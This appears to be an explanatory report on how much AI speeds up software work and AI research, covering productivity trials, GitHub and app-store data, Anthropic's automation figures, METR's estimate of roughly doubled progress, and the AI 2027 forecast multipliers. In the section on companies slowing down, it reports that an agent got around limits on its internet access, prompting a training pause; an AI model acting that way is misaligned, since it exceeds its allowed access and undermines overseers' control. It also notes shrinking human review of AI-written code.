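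In an earlier trial at Google, 96 engineers did the same task. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, found that AI reduced the time needed by about 21 percent, though with a wide confidence interval. The two results are compatible, since knowing their own project probably helps people less on a set task.

Both trials used tools that are now old. One of METR's participants wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that newer models already needed much less guidance, and that citing the slowdown three months later would be a mistake.

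### A second trial that lost its best cases

METR began another trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the results separately for ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. The last column shows the change in time as a change in speed.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
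| 10 who took part again | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both newer intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference. A bigger problem is that 30 to 50 percent of the developers told METR they had kept tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI would cut from 20 hours to 2, which are the tasks where AI helps most.

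Some developers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One participant finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

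*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate how much the missing tasks and developers would have added to the speedup. The overall speedup rises from 6 percent to about 20 percent under assumptions that the analyst chose to favour AI. These assumptions are guesses, but Amdahl's law suggests that a few tasks with very large speedups may not change the total much. If a fifth of a developer's workload went ten times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the whole workload would go only 1.2 times as fast.

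### What people say about their own work

Surveys give higher numbers. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. For speed, the median was 3 times.

AI can increase people's speed much more than the value of their work, because they take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might spend nine hours on ordinary work and one hour using AI to build a chart display that would have taken 21 hours by hand. The same work would have taken 30 hours without AI, so the researcher was three times as fast. But if the display is worth no more than another hour of ordinary work, the day's work is no more valuable than it would have been without AI.

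Even the answers about value are hard to trust. In the 2025 trial, developers misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, although they had just done the work. The survey also probably attracted enthusiasts, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. Two questions about value that should have produced roughly the same answer produced noticeably different ones.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, so they may have corrected for the usual optimism, or overcorrected. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. One of the others seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that this had increased output more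 than value.

Respondents estimated their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The rise is plausible given how much the tools improved, but the 2025 figure relies on people's memory of a year earlier.

Self-reports also affect estimates of whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for the acceleration to sustain itself. The gains engineers report imply about 9 percent per point, and the true figure is probably lower if they overstate those gains.

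### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the main version.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests written per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 by the end of the study, an increase by a factor of 2.09. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, increased by a factor of 2.31.

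Other things at the company changed over the same period, so He and colleagues also compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two alternative methods gave multipliers of about 1.14 and 1.18, neither clearly different from no effect. He and colleagues think those methods underestimate a gain that grows with use. AI very likely raised output, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

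The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose along with the total. They worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues could not measure what the added code was worth to the company or its customers.

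The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also commented on fewer of the changes they approved.

The company was unusually well placed to benefit because it had no limit on AI spending and many recently started projects. In projects from before 2022, the gain was only about 12 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on what a typical company would have achieved.

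### From lines of code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the gain at more stages of the production process. They studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and compared each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

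| What they counted | Output after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every step between writing code and releasing it, from 17.3 times as much code to 1.3 times as many releases. The pattern is much the same for each kind of tool. For example, autocomplete alone raised lines of code by 228 percent and releases by 10 percent.

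Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and the software download site SourceForge. Overall, more new apps came out from mid-2025, especially in the Apple and Chrome stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users.

Some of the shrinkage may come from measuring output in lines of code, since AI tends to write more lines for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47 percent more lines per hour of expected work, even though they finished more slowly. A large part of the 17-fold increase may therefore not have been a real gain.

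The drop from commits to releases is harder to dismiss, but the two figures cover partly different people. The release figure leaves out everyone who had published nothing in the weeks before adopting AI, which for one of the agents reduces the sample from about 57,000 developers to 7,000. The data also cover only public projects, so they miss the software that companies build for themselves.

Code can also be left out of a product because it isn't good enough. Parker Whitfill and colleagues at METR (2026) asked four people who maintain open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems that checks answers with automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

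The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were. The adjustment was based on their reviews of 47 changes that people had written and the projects had long since accepted. They approved only 68 percent of those. Some of the AI changes broke other code or did not solve the problem, while others were just badly written.

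The AI systems had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The result is therefore weak evidence of what AI can achieve with feedback, but much better evidence that a benchmark score overstates how much work is ready to use.

### Three explanations for the shrinking gain

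Demirer and colleagues think human work is the bottleneck, because people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide when to publish it. Evidence from He and colleagues partly supports this. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to approval than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects and found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review. They also closed faster than those made by people alone or by AI alone. Waiting for review therefore can't be the only thing keeping the gain from AI small.

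The extra output might be worth less than the rest, because developers presumably did their most valuable work first even before they had AI. This would explain why the number of new apps rises without more people using them, and why workers report larger gains in speed than in value. It is also possible that good new apps take longer than three months to find an audience.

Companies may need time to reorganise around the new tools. In He and colleagues' data, output rose by only about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, but was nearly twice its earlier level after nine months. Either experience or better models could explain that growth, since several new models came out during those months. He and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by looking for jumps in output after each release. But they found an equally large jump after a made-up release date in a month with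 no new model, so the two explanations can't be separated using their data.

Two experiments could help distinguish between these explanations. In the first, a company could give extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams. If review is the bottleneck, those teams should finish more software that people use. If the extra work has little value, they would publish more software, but its use would hardly rise. To test for slow reorganisation, the company could keep some teams on the same AI model for a year and see whether their gains continued to grow. None of these studies has tried either experiment.

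More capable AI could remove a bottleneck in code review by writing code that needs less checking, and companies will eventually finish reorganising. But if the extra output has little value, faster coding will not help much unless AI also gets better at choosing what to build.

### As long as people do part of the work

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI-written code and the human work that follows it is only 0.25. As with research labour and experiment compute, an elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on the gain. If human effort at the next stage stayed the same, unlimited code could raise that stage's output by at most this factor:

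ceiling = 1 / (1 − θ)^(σ/(1 − σ))

σ is the elasticity, and θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the amount of code rises by 1 percent. With σ at 0.25, the ceiling is only 1.26 times if θ is 0.5, and 4.6 times if θ is 0.99. A thousandfold gain would require 1 − θ, the weight of the human work, to be one billionth.

This is a much stricter limit than Amdahl's law, but it applies only while people do the later work without better help from AI. AI did not completely take over a process in any of these studies, so they can't show how fast a fully automated process would go. If people keep reviewing and choosing the work, the studies are better evidence about the next few years than about full automation.

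AI research also differs from ordinary software development in ways that could make the gain larger or smaller. A company that finds a faster way to train its models can use it immediately, without waiting for customers to discover it. But the company needs enough computing power to test the idea, which is rarely a problem for someone building an app.

The company that He and colleagues studied had already begun to automate code review. Most of its pull requests now get an automated review, and almost a third get no human review. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not increase, which suggests that the human part of the work could shrink quickly. But that measure includes only mistakes that someone has noticed, and developers may take longer to notice mistakes when they read less of the code.

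## What AI companies' own data show

Anthropic and OpenAI report that AI now does a large and quickly growing share of their research and engineering. Their models are improving faster than before, but the speedup is much smaller than the increase in automation. The best outside estimate, from November 2026, is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did until late 2025. Nearly all of the data comes from the companies, and outsiders can't check most of it.

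### Code written by Claude

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025, when it released its coding agent, Claude Code. The company's leaders have given figures of 90 percent or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure covers only lines that went into production and can be traced to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its records omit some of Claude's work and people didn't type all of the remaining lines by hand.

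The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up engineers' work. If Claude wrote every line of a program but engineers spent as long checking the code as they would have spent writing it, they would save no time.

Output per engineer is more informative. The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years in which the number had hardly changed. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. The company also says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, and that many of its staff now consider Claude's code about as good as human code.

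METR (2026) asked what 8 times as much code would imply for research if each line were as good and as concise as before. In every standard economic model it tried, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. One of these, the Cobb-Douglas model, makes research output proportional to:

code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. If β is one half and the amount of other work stays the same, 8 times as much code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

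The assumption about the quality and length of the code matters a lot. If Claude uses twice as many lines as a person for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and research output only doubles. The gap between code and output could be larger still. In Demirer and colleagues' GitHub data, 17 times as much code came with only 1.3 times as many releases.

### What Anthropic's staff say

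In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so the answers should exclude unimportant extra work that AI made easy. Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

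Staff estimates have since risen sharply. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, on average. That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR, which collected the figure from informal Slack polls and interviews, considers it very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain is not the same as the company's.

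Anthropic also gives examples of single jobs that AI finished extremely fast. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of software error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic presents this as work that nobody would have done without AI, so the company did not save four years of labor.

### How much of the research Claude leads

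Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure AI's role in all of the company's AI research and development, not just coding. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

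In August 2026, 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work was at AL4, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic had its own models rate the work using Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and says there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Without a standard method, the same percentage at another company might mean something quite different.

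About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform that month, while leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers. If an agent could do everything a researcher does, Anthropic's research workforce would already have grown many times over. But by most estimates the pace of progress has only roughly doubled, so either a typical agent contributes far less than a researcher, or extra labour adds little without more chips, or both.

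OpenAI has published less detailed figures. In September 2026, it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. It next aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

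OpenAI also said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable for research. But OpenAI did not give the actual share. It must have started at 1 percent or less, and could have risen from 0.01 percent to 1 percent or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent, which would mean very different things for how research works at OpenAI. The figure also measures an input to research rather than its results.

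### Whether the models are improving faster

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes closer to measuring results, because it tracks how well finished models perform. The best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested which curve best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models were the cause. A new type of model can therefore speed up progress even if people did all the research behind it.

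The writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the rate of progress had not kept rising since then. He seems to be right about the public models in the ECI. A feedback loop strong enough to matter should make the yearly gain grow, and so far the gain has stayed within a narrow range. But public models can lag behind the ones companies use internally, so the index could miss a recent acceleration.

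*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, again found no sustained doubling caused by AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the card's estimate of the speedup as at least 1.5 times.

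The most thorough assessment so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined unpublished data on models, computing power and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main results, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress before then:

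| METR's estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and included unreleased Anthropic models, which affected the result. Anthropic had reported a speedup of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it had newer data. The figure for all developers is lower, which could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, exaggerating its later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

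The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster at those than at others. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison, which would make any later period look fast. A doubled pace is a reasonable central estimate for well-specified tasks, but a much smaller speedup is hard to rule out.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

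METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that Anthropic did not achieve this acceleration by increasing its training computation faster than before, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives a progress multiplier of about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.1 over METR's plausible range for the pace. These multipliers are slightly too low if AI was already helping before October 2025.

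Nobody outside the two organisations can verify the 80 percent. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

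Still, METR's access makes its estimate more credible than Anthropic's alone, and METR reached some conclusions of its own. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the report's private version implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

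### Why so much automation produces a modest speedup

Amdahl's law explains part of the gap. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A more realistic example also includes a speedup in the work that people and AI share. Suppose the work Claude leads goes 10 times as fast, the 64 percent that is shared goes twice as fast, and the remaining 10 percent does not change. Research then takes 45 percent of the original time, so it goes 2.2 times as fast, even though AI is heavily involved in 90 percent of the work.

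The work left to humans can also grow as AI speeds up the rest. Anthropic says that reviewing code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it, and that its staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue. The company has begun to automate code review too. In a retrospective test, an AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai.

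Progress also speeds up less than staff do, because research needs chips as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. In the Cobb-Douglas model, labour would then have an exponent of one-third, and doubling every researcher's output would make progress 2^(1/3), or 1.26, times as fast. The table applies this calculation to the gains that Anthropic's staff report, and also shows the results with an exponent of one-half.

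| Gain in researchers' output | Speed of progress, exponent 1/3 | Speed of progress, exponent 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 2.3 times | 3.5 times |
| 1,000 times | 10 times | 32 times |

A twelvefold gain per person is therefore compatible with a roughly doubled pace, although the twelvefold figure may still be wrong. By the same formula, a thousandfold speedup with an exponent of one-third would take a billion times as much research labour.

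### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Companies have been giving AI agents more and more computing power. That alone can speed up research until the companies have no more computing power to add, so a doubled pace of research does not show that AI progress has become self-sustaining.

Cunningham and colleagues use three numbers to test whether acceleration could continue without such extra inputs:

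returns to research × research gain per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The returns to research are r from the feedback equation. The research gain per ECI point is the proportional increase in research effort when AI's ECI score rises by one point. The 6.5 is roughly how many points a model's score rises when its training computation is multiplied by e, or about 2.7. The test assumes that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount.

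If algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, the next model scores 0.065 points higher. If each point adds 15 percent to research effort, that gain adds about 1 percent. With r equal to 1, this is just enough for efficiency to keep growing at the same rate, so progress accelerates only if each point adds more than 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, the switch to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

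The actual gain seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the uplift grew from nothing to the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff report, which is about 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points.

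This is probably an overestimate for the period as a whole. The fourfold figure was self-reported by people using Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. It also covers only staff output, while the test requires the effect on all research effort, including experiments. If labour has an exponent of one-third, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent per point.

However, the gain per point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic staff said their productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the company's best internal model in October. At 15 percent per point, a doubling takes about five points. If the two models were less than five points apart, these answers, taken literally, would put Anthropic past the threshold, but they are too unreliable to establish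 that.

### How solid the three numbers are

The value of r is the easiest to dispute. Cunningham and colleagues use 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Other estimates of efficiency growth change the result considerably:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.63 | 24% |
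| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess for all stages of training, the threshold falls below the estimated 9 percent, and AI progress would already be able to sustain its own acceleration. The growth of research effort is also uncertain, and the assumption that it triples each year leaves out most of the recent growth in AI agents. If effort now grows fivefold a year while efficiency triples, r is 0.68 and the threshold rises to about 23 percent.

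The growth of the ECI doesn't settle whether efficiency grows threefold or tenfold each year. If it grows threefold, better algorithms should add about 7 points a year, and four- to fivefold growth in training computation should add another 9 to 10, slightly more in total than the 14 to 16 points a year that models have gained. But if training computation has recently stopped growing much, as Ho suspects, tenfold growth in efficiency would add 15 points a year by itself.

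Cunningham and colleagues consider the 6.5 the best measured of the three, because the index has risen steadily with the logarithm of computation over a wide range. Its weakness is that it assumes better algorithms and more computation are interchangeable. An advance that helps mainly in large training runs, like the Transformer, might raise capability by more or less than the 6.5 implies.

The research gain per point is by far the least certain number. Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate it, by multiplying two quantities. The first is the percentage increase in copies of a model that would be worth the same as one point of capability, which older data suggest is 15 to 30 percent. The second is the share of research spending that goes into running AI researchers, which no company has published.

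If that share were 10 percent, each point would add only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort. To reach 15 percent per point, companies would have to spend half to all of their research budgets on running AI. The threshold looks much further away by this method, although the 15 to 30 percent estimate combines two studies of different tasks and older models. The 100-fold increase at OpenAI suggests the share could be rising fast.

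In a METR note, two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Chan and colleagues also think productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. On the current evidence, r could be anywhere between 0.6 and 2, so AI companies could have passed the threshold or still be far from it. Passing it might also bring only a growth spurt.

### What companies could publish

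Much of this uncertainty is avoidable, since the companies already have many of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues list what they would like to see:

| What the test needs | Weakness of existing data | Data they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Training computation since 2024 is mostly a guess | Training computation of new models, and efficiency at several scales |
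| Growth of human research effort | Staff counts include people who do no research | Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate |
| Spending on experiments | Nobody knows how companies divide their experiments among research areas | Experiment compute by area and over time |
| Spending on AI researchers | No data at all | Computing power used to run AI for research |
| Research gain from better AI | Mostly self-reports | A randomised trial of more capable models |

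Data on the share of technical advances that AI systems produce would be more useful than data on the share of code they write, because a company can merge millions of lines without finding a better way to train a model. A randomised trial could be fairly simple. A company could give its newest model to some research teams a few months before others and compare how much progress they make.

Companies have reasons not to publish such numbers. The spending figures would help competitors, and Anthropic's explanation for its redactions suggests it would object to releasing some of them. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report standard measures to officials and outside auditors, who could check them without making them public. Anthropic has given METR this kind of access, but it did so voluntarily and decided what METR could reveal.

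### When companies choose to slow down

The pace of progress also depends on companies' decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. That same month, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, while METR was still collecting data at Anthropic.

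These pauses make the trend harder to interpret. A company that stops training for a month will show less progress that year even if AI has made its researchers much faster. Outside opposition can have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance.

METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop Anthropic from advancing over the following twelve months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

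## Surveys and forecasts that put a number on the speedup

By October 2026, AI was probably making Anthropic's models improve somewhat less than twice as fast as they would have without it. Forecasts of much larger speedups are about AI systems that don't exist yet, so they rely on judgment and small polls. In most of them, AI software improves roughly 5 to 25 times faster around the time AI takes over research. Multipliers in the hundreds and thousands come mainly from AI 2027, and the only data behind the highest ones is a survey of eight people.

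### The milestones in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, published in April 2025, starts when AI can do all the coding in AI research and ends when AI is far better than people at every kind of thinking. The table shows the stages in between. The last column gives their median estimate of how long people would need to reach the next stage without AI's help and with a fixed stock of chips.

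| Stage | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Codes as well as the best engineer, 30 times faster, with 30 agents for every human researcher | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all of AI research | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median | 250 | 95 years |
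| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by a similar margin at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – |

They expect AI to get from the first stage to the last in about a year. People alone would need about 118 years, so the average speedup would be roughly 100 times. The multiplier of 2,000 applies only at the end. This sum is only a rough guide, because medians don't add up exactly and the ranges are very wide. For the last gap, the 80 percent interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

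Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch about these stages. Three of them estimated that getting from the second stage to the third would take people alone 11.5 years and AI one year, which implies an average speedup of about 12. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own medians for the same step, 19 years and 0.3 years, imply a speedup of about 60.

### How they arrived at 5 and 25

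For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would go about 100 times faster but that experiments would still take time to run. They then guessed how much more a company could get out of its chips if coding took almost no time:

| Gain | Guessed speedup |
|---|---|
| Giving all the chips to the most important project when it needs them | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
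| Wasting less computing power on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that copies of one AI share | 0.8 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5.8, which they reduced to 5. None of the five numbers is a measurement.

The same method gave a speedup of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. The forecasters thought this was too high and used two other methods. Since the method gave a figure they doubted, there is reason to be wary of its estimate of 5 as well.

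One of these methods starts with a company whose researchers all work 30 times faster but have no more chips, so they have a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thinking. In an informal Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work 60 percent as fast with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent because researchers at leading companies depend more on experiments. They extrapolated to a thirtieth of the computing power and got 22 percent, which they multiplied by 30 to get a speedup of about 7. (Their formula actually gives 26 percent, or a speedup of nearly 8.) Lowering the poll's figure roughly halved the result, which would otherwise have been about 14.

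Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the 7 by 3 because there would be 30 times as many researchers, and by 2.5 because every AI researcher would be as good as the company's best. They then roughly halved the total because copies lack diversity, and arrived at 26. The 3 and the halving are guesses. The 2.5 comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that research would go 6.25 times faster if everyone at their company were as good as the best person instead of the median one. A real company already has some excellent researchers, so Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced the 6.25 to its square root, 2.5.

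The other method uses Forethought's interviews with five AI researchers, whose answers averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to get a figure for software alone, then multiplied by the same 2.5 to get about 24. They were surprised that the two methods agreed so well, but the agreement is mostly luck, since both multiply by 2.5 and their 90 percent ranges are wide, at 8 to 139 and 5 to 112.

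### From 25 to 2,000

The higher multipliers depend on research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The eight people in the survey thought the best researchers' taste alone would make research 3.25 times faster than the median researchers' taste. The superintelligent AI researcher is defined as two such gaps above the best human, which multiplies progress by 3.25², or about 10, and raises the multiplier from 25 to 250.

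Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that the step to superintelligence is 1.25 times as large as the previous step, which would multiply the pace of progress by about 18. They reduced this to 8 because improvements get harder to find, giving a total speedup of 2,000 times (8 × 250).

The result depends heavily on the survey answer. If the best researchers' taste were worth a factor of 2 instead of 3.25, the multiplier for the third stage would be 100, and if it were worth 5, the multiplier would be 625. The survey answer may be too high, because the best-regarded researchers often get the most promising projects and the most chips, and their colleagues can't easily separate those advantages from skill.

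Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that research taste could improve far beyond the human level, since the best researchers are much better than good ones and show no sign of approaching a ceiling. This makes it plausible that AI could choose experiments better than any human, but it doesn't show that each further improvement in taste would be as useful as the last.

In the scenario, the multiplier reaches a million by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they put little effort into that number and that the story would be much the same if the multiplier stopped at 1,000. They also point out that the multiplier is infinite for any discovery that people would never make by themselves. The million is a rough average over such cases, so it doesn't mean that technology would advance a million times faster than today.

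### The argument over Amdahl's law

Soon after AI 2027 came out, the post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argued that some research activities would speed up much less than others and hold back the rest. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who did not work on AI 2027, replied that each milestone is defined by the AI's weakest relevant skill, so a superhuman AI researcher has to be better than people even at the tasks that would otherwise be bottlenecks.

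Kokotajlo and Lifland argue instead that progress could more than double even if researchers spend half their time implementing experiments and AI doesn't speed that up at all. If AI chose much better experiments, the company would need fewer of them. They are right that Amdahl's law limits the speedup on a fixed list of tasks but doesn't rule out finding a shorter list. However, their argument makes the forecast depend even more on research taste.

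In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic withdrew the objection but considered moving the milestones later, because a superhuman AI researcher will probably take longer to build if it has to be good at nearly everything. The critic still found the highest multipliers hard to believe, because a 2,000-fold speedup leaves no room for even very minor delays.

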